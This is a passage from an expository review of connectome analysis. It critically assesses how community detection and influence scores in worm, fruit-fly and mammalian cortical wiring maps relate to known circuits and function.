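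That measure may overstate the amount of wiring, because a worm neuron usually makes all its connections along one or two long fibres. Pan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting only the distance from each neuron to its farthest partner, and again found the real network suboptimal.

This is good evidence that economy and short routes alone do not determine the wiring. Pan and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is the need to process information, but they infer this by elimination. The factor could also be something else they did not measure, such as how growing fibres find their partners. Position still matters, since the nine blocks found by Pavlovic and colleagues account for over half the variance in one measure of where the cell bodies lie.

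### Do the communities correspond to functional circuits?

Sohn and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their communities "correspond to experimentally identified functional circuits". They tested it on 84 neurons that earlier researchers had sorted into groups such as chemical sensors, touch sensors, command interneurons and two classes of motor neuron. On a scale where 0 means identical groupings, their communities scored 0.348 against these groups, while random divisions with the same community sizes averaged 0.893.

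The communities matched the labels better than random divisions did, but this is weak evidence that they are circuits. The labels put left and right partners together, and Sohn and colleagues required their communities to do the same. They describe no such requirement for the random divisions, so it may explain some of the better match. The labels are also mostly types of neuron, whereas a circuit combines several types.

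The communities also don't separate motor neurons that drive movement in opposite directions. Class A neurons drive backward movement and class B neurons drive forward movement, but one community contains 13 of the 21 class A neurons and 12 of the 18 class B neurons, and another contains the rest.

Pan and colleagues were more cautious. They compared their six communities with seven known circuits and found no one-to-one match. However, the circuits for feeding and exploration, which share no neurons, were spread over the communities in similar proportions. Since food affects how a worm explores, they took this as a sign that the communities reflect function. The link between feeding and exploration is plausible, but they already knew of it when they interpreted the result.

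Predictions about unstudied neurons would be a better test. Each of the four papers makes some, but none reports an experiment to check them. Pan and colleagues identified 23 neurons with many connections both inside and outside their own community. Twenty already belonged to known circuits, and DVA was known to affect the worm's response to a tap. They predicted that the other two, AVKL and SMBVL, were important for some unknown function.

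According to Emmons, the SMB neurons were known by 2024 to belong to a circuit for turning that inhibits reversals. This fits the prediction but hardly confirms it, because almost any function would have fit. The neurons' many connections may also have been enough to identify them, since Pan and colleagues found that most command interneurons rank as hubs even when the wiring is shuffled.

Sohn and colleagues predicted that the ADA neurons help sense chemicals and the IL2 neurons help sense touch, because other members of their communities do. But Pavlovic and colleagues placed ADA in a block that they labelled "escape/avoidance", although they were unsure of its function. The prediction for ADA would therefore depend on the choice of method. Emmons describes the IL1 and IL2 neurons together as sensing both chemicals and touch near the nose, which does not settle whether IL2 senses touch.

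### Emmons's suggestions for little-studied neurons

Emmons proposes functions for many more neurons. By his count, the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron were still largely unknown in 2024. He suggests that PVR gathers signals from touch and stretch sensors all over the body and influences feeding through RIP. Touch can stop the pharynx from pumping, so an obvious test would be to kill PVR and see whether touch still stops the pumping.

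He also suggests that BDU and PVN carry touch signals to the neurons that control reproduction. BDU receives connections from both head and tail touch cells, so it is unlikely to control which way the worm moves. DVC and PVT have such similar partners that he recommends killing both together, in case one can compensate for the loss of the other.

These ideas are specific enough to test, but the communities contribute little to them. Emmons treats the division as a starting point and gets most of his suggestions by tracing each neuron's own connections. Some of the routes he proposes cross several communities. One runs from ASK, which senses pheromones, through AVH and RIR to AIZ and RIA, and these five classes of neuron lie in four communities. Confirming that route by experiment would show the value of the wiring diagram, but not of dividing it into communities.

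Inferring a neuron's function from its connections or community can be uncertain, as it is for AVG. This neuron connects to three classes of command interneuron and shares a community with them and the touch cells, yet killing it had little or no visible effect on the behaviour of hermaphrodites. Emmons concludes that AVG may mainly guide other neurons during development. He finds no clear role in male behaviour from its connections, but *Sexually dimorphic architecture and function of a mechanosensory circuit in C. elegans* infers from published maps that AVG helps to integrate touch signals in males.

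### Smaller sets of neurons

In *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016) look for smaller patterns. They start from a pair of connected neurons and collect all the neurons connected to both. The more partners two neurons share, the more likely they are to be connected, and this tendency is stronger in the worm than in shuffled graphs.

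Azulay and colleagues found 1,150 connected pairs of neurons with at least five shared partners. They called a pair and its shared partners a homogeneous set if at least half of the partners connected to the pair in the same pattern and so many were unlikely to do so by chance. The 231 homogeneous sets contain about 70% of the worm's synapses.

The "functional roles" in the title come from simulations. For example, the two PHA sensory neurons connect to each other and share many targets. If they excite each other, the simulated circuit amplifies weak signals and briefly stores them. Azulay and colleagues acknowledge that if the neurons inhibit each other, the same wiring could act as a switch that lets only one signal through. They did not know whether the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory, so the wiring is compatible with either role.

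### The touch circuit

Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied how a worm backs away from a light touch near the head and moves forward when touched near the tail. They used a laser to kill the precursors of particular cells, then tested how the worms responded to touch. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* recounts that the wiring diagram came before these experiments. The circuit they identified has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons.

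A touch near the head activates the two ALM cells and AVM. They pass the signal to the AVD and AVA interneurons, which drive the class A motor neurons and move the worm backward. A touch near the tail activates the two PLM cells, which act through PVC and AVB on the class B motor neurons and move it forward. Without AVD, the worm does not respond to a touch near the head, and without PVC it does not respond to one near the tail. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* reports that later work with cell killing, light-controlled neurons and calcium imaging has firmly established that PVC is needed. A fifth pair of interneurons, LUA, connects the tail's touch cells with other interneurons.

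The communities capture part of this circuit:

| Neurons | Part in the response | Sohn and colleagues | Pavlovic and colleagues, block model | Emmons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALM, AVM | Sense touch near the head | Cluster 21 | The two ALM cells are in different blocks | Community 9 |
| AVD, AVA | Drive backward movement | Cluster 21 | AVD in block 5, AVA in block 6 | Community 9 |
| PLM | Sense touch near the tail | Cluster 21 | Block 3, with rear motor neurons | Community 9 |
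| PVC, AVB | Drive forward movement | Cluster 21 | Block 6, with AVA | Community 9 |
| Class A and B motor neurons | Move the body | 25 of 39 in cluster 22, 14 in cluster 21 | Mostly in blocks 3, 4 and 9 | Mostly in community 1 |

Two of the three analyses put the touch cells in the same community as the interneurons they act through. That is a success, since the algorithms used no information about touch. But the same community contains the neurons for both responses to touch and leaves out most of the motor neurons. Someone who knew only the communities could not tell that one set of cells moves the worm backward and another forward.

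The sixth touch receptor, PVM, responds to gentle touch near the tail, but *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape response. Pavlovic and colleagues' block model and Emmons's division both group PVM with PLM, which drives that response, and only experiments on the cells themselves revealed the difference.

The circuit also does not stand out as the densest part of the touch cells' wiring. Emmons calculates that only 11% of their gap-junction connections and 32% of their chemical output, measured by synapse size, go to the command interneurons. Searching for dense connections therefore gives no basis for favouring these links over the rest.

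The touch circuit also gave later researchers specific cells to test. In *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Wicks and Rankin (1995) started from this circuit to find the neurons behind the worm's withdrawal from a tap. They again destroyed identified cells and measured how the response changed.

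## Communities in the wiring of the larval and adult fruit fly

In the worm, researchers could compare communities with circuits already identified by laser experiments. The adult fly has roughly 500 times as many neurons, and researchers have not studied most of them in that way. Fewer than one in ten of the neurons that link its brain with its nerve cord have a known function. Fly studies therefore use communities mostly to suggest what neurons do, and check the communities mainly against anatomy.

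### Nested communities in the larva

Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, fitted a nested block model to Winding and colleagues' published map of the larval brain. They kept the 2,952 neurons that can all reach one another through the wiring, and the 110,677 connections between them. Since many divisions of a graph can fit almost equally well, they sampled 10,000 good ones and found that these formed a single family. The consensus division has seven levels, with 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 36 and 77 communities.

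Betzel and colleagues then compared the communities with labels that biologists had given the neurons, such as a sense or a cell type. Neurons with the same label often lie close together, so any compact group would contain many of them. To allow for this, they compared each overlap with those from randomised labels that kept the same spatial clumping. Almost every function still matched at least one of the ten communities at the fourth level. One community, for example, is rich in neurons for proprioception, the sense of the body's own position.

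The match at coarse scales is looser than the nearly one-to-one correspondence Betzel and colleagues describe. In their own list, taste neurons are concentrated in four of the ten communities, and most communities with a sensory label have more than one. One combines taste with vision, and another combines taste with the gut and breathing, so membership in either would only narrow down an unlabelled neuron's function. Because every taste neuron is also a sensory neuron, a community full of sensory neurons may also score well for taste. Betzel and colleagues say they lack a good statistical correction for this overlap between labels.

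Three of the ten communities consist mostly of interneurons and match no particular sense or movement. Communities in the larva are thus most informative about neurons close to the senses, whose functions are easiest to discover by other means.

The study is more informative about how the communities are structured. A block model, unlike modularity maximisation, can find groups that are not densely connected inside, so Betzel and colleagues could test whether the larva's communities are. They compared every pair of communities, and in 94% of pairs, connections were denser within both communities than between them. Maximising modularity at several levels gave communities similar to the block model's, but in the worm the two methods grouped the command interneurons differently.

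That 94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two communities that hardly connect to each other automatically count as dense inside. The 77 communities form 2,926 pairs, and many of those pairs probably have few connections between them. The agreement between the two methods is better evidence that dense groups are a real feature of the larva's wiring.

Most of the exceptions involve interneurons with many connections. Betzel and colleagues defined the larva's rich club by a cut-off of 172 incoming and outgoing connections and checked it against 1,000 randomised graphs. Many of its members are Kenyon cells, which make up most of the mushroom body, a centre for learning to associate smells with reward or harm. The club has members in eight of the ten communities, but most are in just four.

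Betzel and colleagues also traced the shortest route between every pair of neurons, though real signals need not take it. A typical route starts inside the first neuron's community, crosses to other communities and ends with steps inside the target's community. They conclude that communities strongly constrain how neurons communicate. But routes in artificial graphs generated from the fitted block model showed the same pattern. The pattern therefore follows from the communities and each neuron's number of connections, and it isn't separate evidence about how signals travel.

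### Communities at several scales in the adult brain

In *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome* (2023), Kunin, Guo and colleagues identified communities in the hemibrain, an earlier map of roughly half of an adult female's central brain. Their graph has 21,733 neurons and 2.87 million links, each weighted by the total number of synapses in both directions.

In a graph this size, the resolution limit would hide small circuits. Kunin and colleagues therefore maximised a modified score, generalised modularity density:

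Q_g = Σ_c [L_c/m − (K_c/2m)²] ρ_c^χ

The part in square brackets is ordinary modularity, with synapse counts in place of edge counts. The new factor, ρ_c, is the density of group c, which is the weight of its internal links divided by the number of neuron pairs in it. The researcher chooses χ. When χ is zero, the score is ordinary Q, and raising χ favours small, dense groups.

The ring of 30 fully connected groups described earlier shows the effect. Ordinary modularity is higher when the groups are merged into 15 pairs (Q = 0.888) than when they are kept separate (Q = 0.876). A separate group has a density of 1, so the new factor leaves its contribution unchanged. A merged pair has 21 of its 45 possible edges, a density of 0.47. Setting χ to 0.05 reduces the score for the pairs to 0.855, which is lower than the score for the separate groups.

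In the hemibrain, the number of communities depends heavily on χ:

| χ | Communities |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 175 |
| 0.25 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 |
| 0.75 | 3,076 |
| 1 | 4,421 |

The wiring gives no basis for choosing one row as correct. Kunin and colleagues treat the rows as views at different magnifications, which is reasonable because the communities are roughly nested. On average, at least 85% of a smaller community lies inside one of the original eight.

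Their search also addresses the problem that many divisions are almost equally good. It starts with about 100 divisions and merges any neurons that all of them place in the same community. It then divides the smaller graph again, replaces the worst division with the result, and repeats this until only one division is left. When they ran the search 100 times, almost all pairs of neurons were either always together or always apart. This is reassuring, but it includes pairs from opposite ends of the brain that no sensible division would put together, so it is weaker evidence that neurons near the edge of a community are grouped consistently.

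The eight communities at χ = 0 largely match anatomy that was already known. One is the mushroom body, and another is the fan-shaped body, a layered structure that helps the fly navigate. A third contains much of the pathway that carries smell signals from the antennae into the brain, and a fourth combines the ellipsoid body with a visual pathway that ends there. The smallest has only 88 cells and comes from a region that the hemibrain cuts off, so its boundary reflects the edge of the map.

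Physical proximity doesn't fully explain these results. In the upper part of the brain, neurons that lie side by side fall into two communities. One belongs mainly to the smell pathway, and the other links the fan-shaped body with the mushroom body. Kunin and colleagues present this split as new.

Raising χ divides the fan-shaped body into layers. Anatomists recognised nine in the hemibrain. At χ = 0.1, the algorithm gives four groups, which correspond roughly to layer 1, layer 2, layers 3 to 6 and layers 7 to 9. At χ = 0.5, it separates seven layers. The biggest split, between the upper and lower layers, fits earlier experiments that link the upper layers to arousal and the lower ones to navigation. However, most layers contain several communities at the finer settings.

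The finest settings reveal repeated circuits of only a few neurons. In one region that receives visual signals, 258 of the 346 cells of a type called MC61 fall into small groups that tile the region. The cells in each group usually send signals to the same one or two cells of another type. In the fan-shaped body, cells of types PFG and hDK form similar small groups, and the cells in each group branch in two columns on opposite sides.

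Earlier researchers had described both arrangements and suggested that the PFG and hDK cells help regulate sleep. At a slightly coarser setting, the same community includes a few FB6D and FB6M cells, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that these may also have a role in the circuit. Their suggestion goes beyond the known anatomy, and researchers could test it, for instance by silencing the FB6D cells and measuring how long the flies sleep.

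The match with anatomy is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about function, because the communities could reflect how the brain developed as much as what their neurons do together. Each region of the fly's brain grows from a limited number of stem cells, and the descendants of one stem cell tend to connect densely with one another. Judging by eye, many of these families of cells fit entirely inside one of the eight communities. Pan and colleagues found that shared ancestry did not explain the worm's communities, but it may explain a good part of the fly's.

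Kunin and colleagues write that the function of many communities is not understood and that predictions from them need independent checks. They also warn against drawing conclusions from the absence of a community, because removing uncertain synapses from the map created extra small communities at the finer settings.

### Measuring influence across the brain and nerve cord

The hemibrain map includes no muscles or nerve cord, so researchers can't use it to trace a signal all the way to a movement. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* uses the BANC map, which includes the cord, to estimate how strongly each neuron could affect every other, even those many steps away.

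The calculation imagines switching on one neuron, or a group, at a constant level and letting the activity spread through the wiring until it settles. The activity r of all the neurons follows

τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + s

where s marks the neurons that are switched on and τ sets the speed. Each entry w_ij in the matrix W is the share of neuron i's input synapses that come from neuron j. The first term makes activity fade, and the second passes it along the connections. When nothing changes any more, the left side is zero and

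r = (I − W)⁻¹s = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term Ws is the effect through direct connections, W²s is the effect through two steps, and so on, so the result adds up all possible routes. The BANC researchers ignore connections of fewer than five synapses. They also rescale W so that its largest eigenvalue is 0.99, which stops activity from growing without limit as it goes round loops.

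Activity in this model falls steeply with each step, so the score is its logarithm, with 24 added to make the results positive. The most common score is about 20 for neurons with a direct connection and 5 for those without one. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in modelled activity.

In the earlier four-neuron example, the threshold removes the weak connection from C to B. All the input to B and C then comes from A, while D gets 9/17 of its input from B and 8/17 from C. Switching on A at a level of 1 therefore raises D by 9/17 + 8/17 = 1. The result is still 1 if C inhibits D, although a signed sum would subtract C's 8/17.

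The score deliberately ignores whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory. The BANC researchers point out that the signs of some connections are unknown, and that an inhibitory neuron can start a movement by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Both points are fair, but ignoring signs means that a high score doesn't show whether a neuron triggers a movement or prevents it.

"Influence" is also a strong word for what this score measures. In a test on the FlyWire brain, the score closely tracked the number of steps between neurons (R² = 0.94). The BANC paper describes it as an efficient way to estimate the effective distance between two cells, and says that no particular value guarantees an important interaction.

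### Local loops between senses and muscles

The BANC researchers first applied the score to 16,140 sensory neurons and 1,033 effector neurons, which drive muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs. They grouped the neurons by body part and found that, for most groups of effector neurons, the strongest influence comes from sensory neurons in the same part. For example, sensory neurons in the pharynx most strongly influence the pharynx's motor neurons.

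Among the 14 body parts that have both kinds of neuron, the 14 scores within a part were significantly higher than the 182 between parts. The neurons that connect directly to effector neurons also act mostly within one body part or on related parts nearby.

The BANC paper interprets this as a set of local feedback loops. A movement of the pharynx changes what its sensors detect, and the sensors then adjust the movement. The wiring shows the route from sensor to muscle, but the route from muscle back to sensor passes through the body and must be inferred, which is safe for most muscles.

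Biologists already knew of such loops in the insect nerve cord and the vertebrate spinal cord. The new claim is that they occur throughout the fly's nervous system and are consistently the strongest influence on its outputs. The data support this when influence is measured by distance through the wiring. It is less clear that this pattern reveals a special design for feedback, because neurons tend to connect with their neighbours and the score is higher for shorter routes. Comparing the scores with those from a null model that keeps the effect of physical distance would help separate the two explanations.

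Strong local routes also don't show that local control dominates during behavior, because a weaker signal from the brain could still determine whether a loop operates.

### Seventeen clusters of neurons in the neck

Signals between the brain and the nerve cord pass through the neck. BANC contains 1,316 descending neurons, whose cell bodies are in the brain, and 1,849 ascending neurons, whose cell bodies are in the cord. Both kinds make many output synapses in both the brain and the cord, although their names suggest one-way traffic.

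The clustering of these 3,165 neurons does not look for dense connections. Instead, it groups neurons that have similar partners:

1. For each type of neuron, the BANC researchers listed the connections to and from all its partners, and they calculated how similar every two lists were.
2. They reduced the table of similarities from 1,228 dimensions to 319, dropping those that random noise could explain.
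3. They joined the most similar types step by step into a tree and used an automatic rule to cut it into clusters, with a minimum size of eight.

This gave 17 clusters. Thirteen are named after a behaviour or bodily function, such as walking, grooming or feeding, and four have sensory names, such as tactile. The researchers named each cluster based on the sensors that influence it, the outputs it influences and earlier experimental findings about any of its members. The table shows how they named four of the clusters.

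| Cluster | Strong influence from | Strong influence on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Detectors of looming and small moving objects; mechanical sensors | Wing and leg motor neurons; hormone-releasing cells |
| Reproduction | Touch, taste and harm sensors | Uterus and reproductive tract; organs that release hormones into the blood |
| Probing (touching food before eating) | Touch and taste sensors on the outside of the mouthparts | Front legs, proboscis and pharynx |
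| Feeding | Taste sensors inside the mouth and gut | Pharynx, crop, salivary glands and hormone cells that act on the gut |

The threat-response cluster has the best support because it contains most of the ascending and descending neurons that experiments had already linked to threats. The probing cluster's name is based on a plausible account of what its inputs and outputs would be useful for.

Experiments have established functions for only 9.3% of the ascending and descending neurons, or about 294 cells. Neurons with similar known functions generally lie close together when plotted by their connections, which is evidence that connections carry information about behaviour. The BANC paper extrapolates from this pattern to assign a tentative role to every ascending and descending neuron.

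The known functions also helped to name the clusters, so they can't serve as an independent test of those names. A fairer test would hide the functions of some known neurons, name the clusters without them, and check how often the names match the hidden functions. An even better test would silence unstudied neurons from the probing cluster and check whether the fly still probes its food normally.

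Other results follow partly from the method. The paper reports that neurons in the same cluster have more similar influences than neurons in different clusters. But the clusters group neurons with similar connections, and influence is calculated from the same connections. Likewise, the link between the reproduction cluster and the uterus can't confirm the cluster's name, because the name was based partly on that link.

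### What the clusters add to tracing single neurons

The paper's most specific predictions come from following individual neurons. The descending neuron DNp10 makes a fly extend its legs for landing when a surface looms towards it. In BANC, DNp10 connects to the motor neurons that extend part of the leg. The ascending neuron AN06B002 receives signals from leg sensors and appears to inhibit DNp10. The BANC researchers suggest that touching the surface activates AN06B002, which stops the extension.

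If they are right, silencing AN06B002 should leave the leg extending for too long after the fly has touched down. Both neurons belong to the postural control cluster, but the prediction depends on their own connections and on whether each synapse is predicted to be excitatory or inhibitory. It would be equally well supported if the algorithm had put them in different clusters. Emmons's suggestions for the worm don't depend on cluster assignments either.

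The clusters are more important to the account of how behaviours interact. The BANC researchers averaged the influence of each cluster on every other and kept the strongest links. The clusters for walking and threat response strongly influence the one for postural control, and those for flight steering and head orienting influence each other. The researchers compare this arrangement with subsumption architecture, a way of building robots from simple controllers in which one controller can use or override another.

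The comparison is suggestive, but the scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition. Overriding a behaviour means suppressing it, and the score would be equally high if the walking cluster excited postural control. The paper gives example circuits with predicted signs, including one in which a mechanical threat could stiffen the legs and suppress walking. These make the idea more believable for those cells, but they don't establish the sign of the average link between two clusters with dozens or hundreds of neurons each.

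One of the paper's arguments against a simple chain of command relies on neuron counts rather than clusters. There are 1,316 descending neurons but only 1,031 effector neurons by the paper's main count. The brain would hardly need so many descending neurons if it only sent a few standard commands to the cord. Neurons in the same cluster also differ in their exact inputs and outputs, so the fly may use them to produce many versions of one action.

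### Thirteen networks across the whole nervous system

To see how the neck neurons fit into the rest of the nervous system, the BANC researchers used a second method that does look for densely connected groups. They left out sensory and effector neurons. They also excluded the roughly 72,000 neurons that lie entirely within the optic lobes, because those would have dominated the result. Removing poorly connected cells left 50,568 neurons.

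The method, spectral clustering, ignores the direction of connections by averaging the normalised connections in the two directions between each pair of neurons. It describes each neuron by 13 numbers, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these averages (the graph Laplacian), so that densely linked neurons get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the neurons into 13 groups.

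The BANC researchers chose 13 as the number of networks. They say it gave the level of detail they needed and that the groups mostly matched visible boundaries in a two-dimensional plot of the neurons. The number is therefore a convenient choice, and the analysis provides no evidence that the fly has exactly 13 networks.

Most of the networks are recognizable from their names, such as leg nerve cord, posterior brain, right visual and central complex related. The visual and olfactory systems each appear as separate left and right networks. This is a small check on the method, which used no information about which side a neuron was on. Many networks extend through the neck and include neurons from both the brain and the nerve cord, which earlier maps of only one or the other couldn't show.

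Most of the 17 clusters are split across two or three of these networks. The BANC researchers take this as a sign that descending neurons often bridge networks. A simpler explanation is that grouping neurons by similar partners and grouping them by dense connections can give different results, as in the earlier four-neuron example.

Ascending and descending neurons have a larger share of their partners outside their own network than other neurons do, which is better evidence that they act as bridges. This direct count doesn't depend on the 17 clusters, but it does depend on the boundaries of the 13 networks.

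Ten of the 13 networks have an above-median influence on at least one group of effector neurons, which fits the BANC researchers' view that many parts of the nervous system share control of behaviour. The exceptions are the two olfactory networks, which contain most of the mushroom body, and the network around the central complex, which handles navigation. The researchers propose that these three supervise a limited set of actions, mainly in walking and flight. They base this on the wiring and on evidence that damage to these regions has limited and specific effects on behaviour.

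But a low score mainly means that a region is many steps from the muscles. A supervisory region would probably be in that position, and so would a region that deals with perception or memory and has little to do with choosing actions. Circuit studies of the central complex give much stronger evidence of what it does than its low score does.

### Missing synapses

All these results depend on the 18% of detected synapses that have an identified neuron on both sides, less than half the share in the FlyWire or male maps. If the missing synapses were a random sample, the effect would be modest, because the influence score uses each connection's share of a neuron's input instead of its raw size. The BANC researchers also found that normalised counts for connections between matching cell types agreed well across maps.

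The losses are not random, however. Kenyon cells average 36.6 outgoing synaptic links in BANC, compared with about 200 in the FlyWire brain. At that rate, a connection with 20 synapses would typically appear with only about four, and the threshold of five would delete it. Kenyon cells make up most of the mushroom body, which the paper describes as supervisory because of its low influence. Some of that low influence could come from undetected synapses. Repeating the calculation with mushroom body synapses from a more complete map would show how much.

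The BANC researchers have since released a version with about 259 million detected synaptic links, up from 218 million. They trained its detector on more images from BANC itself, whereas the detector used for these results was trained largely on images of a previously imaged brain. Comparing the two versions could show which clusters and networks persist when the synapse data change, without a second fly.

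### What a male fly can test

A second fly is still needed to find out whether the groups are typical of the species or specific to this animal. The BANC researchers picked their female after watching her walk through a Y-shaped maze. She turned right in 70% of 582 choices, which put her at the 97th percentile for this kind of bias. Her bias probably matters little for feeding or grooming, but it's a reason to be careful about small left-right differences in steering circuits.

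The male connectome of September 2026 also covers both the brain and nerve cord, so it allows a direct comparison. Berg and colleagues' grouping of the male's neck neurons, described earlier, supports the broad idea that routes from senses to muscles are informative about behaviour, but it does not replicate the 17 clusters. According to the BANC paper, the male study looked for the routes that could carry the greatest flow from sensory to effector neurons, whereas the 17 clusters come from similarities in direct connections. The two methods could produce different groups from identical wiring, or similar groups for different reasons.

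A replication would run the same clustering on both flies and compare how it groups the cell types they share. The adjusted Rand index would measure agreement without relying on the names of the clusters. This matters because the two maps share many labels. BANC took most of its cell types from earlier maps, including one of a male nerve cord, so a "walking" cluster in both animals could partly reflect shared information about which neurons do what.

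Most neurons in the female should have a counterpart in the male. The BANC researchers estimate that up to 9% of the neurons in the female's nerve cord have a different shape in males and that about 2% exist only in females. In the central brain, around 2.4% of neurons differ between the sexes, according to an earlier estimate. The reproduction cluster is therefore the most likely to differ, while the walking and grooming clusters should look much the same if they are real.

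Disagreement between the two flies' clusters would be harder to interpret, because the male map has more than twice BANC's share of usable synapses. One check would be to delete synapses from the male map until it is as incomplete as BANC, removing more from Kenyon cells than from others, and then cluster it again. If the male's original clusters broke up, a mismatch between the two flies would be weak evidence of a biological difference.

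## Dense connections between areas of mammalian cortex

The worm and fly maps show individual neurons. A mammal's cortex, the outer layer of its brain, has ten million to ten billion neurons, depending on the species, and maps of the whole cortex instead show connections between areas. An area is a patch of cortex with its own tissue structure and connections, such as V1, the primary visual area. Researchers recognise about 41 areas in each half of a mouse's cortex and 180 in each half of a human's.

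Most pairs of cortical areas are directly connected, and in the mouse nearly all are. A graph that records only which areas are connected therefore has few distinct groups. Weighting the connections by strength makes groups reappear, but strength falls steeply with distance, so these groups may reflect little more than which areas are neighbours.

### Measuring connections with tracers

To find an area's inputs, researchers inject it with a retrograde tracer, a dye that axon endings absorb and carry back to their cell bodies. They then count the dyed cell bodies in every other area. Injections differ in how much dye the axons take up, so the usual measure of strength is a proportion, the fraction of labelled neurons (FLN). *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, for example, uses this measure for the macaque monkey:

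FLN from area j to area i = labelled neurons in j / labelled neurons in all areas except i

An anterograde tracer travels the other way, from cell bodies to axon endings, and shows where an area sends its signals. Researchers usually estimate the strength of those connections from brightness, which is harder to measure reliably than the number of cells.

A link in the resulting graph means only that at least one neuron in one area sends an axon to the other. The tracer does not show which cells in the target area receive the signal. The map also combines data from different animals, because each animal typically provides data on the inputs to only one area. Connections within areas are left out. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) reports that these make up about 80% of all connections in macaque cortex.

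### How many of the possible links exist

The density of a graph is the share of possible links that exist. For *A weighted and directed interareal connectivity matrix for macaque cerebral cortex*, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2014) injected tracers into 29 of the macaque's 91 areas and found 1,615 pathways, a third of them previously unreported. Links are fully known in both directions only among the 29 injected areas. Of the 29 × 28 = 812 possible one-way links between them, 536 exist, a density of 66%. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* gives a density of 62% after eleven more injections. *Network topology of the marmoset connectome* gives 63% for 55 areas in the marmoset, a smaller monkey.

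Some earlier estimates of the macaque's density, between 5% and 25%, came from combining published studies and counting every untested link as absent. The measured density also depends on the method's sensitivity, because many of the newly found links are weak. Excluding links that average fewer than ten labelled neurons per injection would reduce the macaque's density from 66% to 53%. But earlier studies had already reported 37% of the excluded links, so many of them are probably real.

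The mouse figure is higher still, at 97%. *The Mouse Cortical Connectome, Characterized by an Ultra-Dense Cortical Graph, Maintains Specificity* (Gămănuţ, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) reports 334 of the 342 possible links among 19 areas, based on 27 injections in those areas and a map that divides the cortex into 47 parts. The result was consistent between animals. In five areas injected more than once, 581 of 598 possible links appeared, and links averaging more than 24 labelled neurons almost always did.

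This contradicts a widely used map that Oh and colleagues published in 2014, which put the connection density of mouse cortex at 35% to 53%. Their whole-brain map used 469 injections of an anterograde tracer, according to *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes*. More than 70% of the injection sites covered several areas, so Oh and colleagues used a statistical model to infer what each area contributed.

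Gămănuţ and colleagues reexamined 26 of the injections that stayed within one area and found a density of 92%. The model had dropped 164 of the 478 links visible in these raw data. Ypma and Bullmore (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network*, point out that background noise adds to the measured signal even where there are no axons, which makes weak links hard to detect. The noise can also make an absent link look like a weak one, so the raw 92% may be too high. Their own model of the same data gave a density of 73%.

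Gămănuţ and colleagues' estimate of 97% density could be too high if tracer leaked into neighbouring areas or entered damaged axons passing through the injection site. They excluded injections that spilled over a border and argue that damaged axons contributed very little, but they still extrapolated from 19 areas to the whole cortex. The evidence that mouse cortical areas are densely connected is strong, but the exact percentage depends on how weak a connection can be and still count.

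### Why density hides communities and weights reveal them

Modularity (Q) stays low when nearly every link exists, because no group can have many more internal links than chance predicts. Only eight links are missing among the 19 mouse areas. Even if all eight were between a group of nine areas and a group of ten, which would favour separating them, that division would have a Q of about −0.02, lower than the 0 for leaving all the areas together.

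The macaque's unweighted graph can be more modular because long links are often absent. About 99% of possible links exist between areas within 10 mm of each other, but fewer than 40% exist between areas more than 40 mm apart.

Weights add much more information, because the strongest connections to an area can have about 100,000 times as many labelled neurons as the weakest. An example with two imaginary visual areas, V1 and V2, and two touch areas, S1 and S2, shows their effect. Each column gives the FLN values from one injection:

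| from / injected area | V1 | V2 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | – | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| V2 | 0.98 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| S1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.98 |
| S2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | – |

All 12 possible links between the four areas exist. If each link counts equally, separating vision from touch leaves 4 links within groups, compared with 6 expected by chance. Q is then −0.17, and the highest Q comes from putting all the areas in one group. Deleting every link below 0.05 leaves four links, all within the two pairs, and raises Q to 0.5. Keeping all the links but weighting them by FLN gives nearly the same Q, 0.48, so the weak links obscure the pairs only when they count as much as the strong ones.

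Real cortex behaves somewhat like this. Gămănuţ and colleagues identified two subnetworks in the mouse's weighted connections, one with strong links among visual areas and another with strong inputs to the touch areas. Keeping only the strongest 90 of the 334 links made these subnetworks clearer. In the macaque, the strongest 24% of links also group areas by region.

The evidence for this sharpening comes from drawings in which links act like springs, pulling strongly connected areas together. The drawings make the grouping easy to see but do not measure how much stronger it is than in a null model. The mouse's groups are also weaker than the macaque's, with strong connections from one group to another, including one from V1 to the area that processes touch from the whiskers.

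Deleting weak links may remove connections that matter, because nobody knows what they do. Some recur from animal to animal, so they are not all errors. A weighted analysis keeps them and needs no cut-off.

### The exponential distance rule

In both species, the number of axons falls exponentially with their length:

p(d) ∝ e^(−λd)

where p(d) is the relative number of axons of length d, and λ sets how quickly it falls. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout*, give λ as 0.19 per millimetre in the macaque, based on over 6.4 million labelled neurons, and 0.78 in the mouse, based on about 2 million. The number of axons therefore drops to 37% of its previous value with every 5.2 mm of extra length in the macaque and every 1.3 mm in the mouse.

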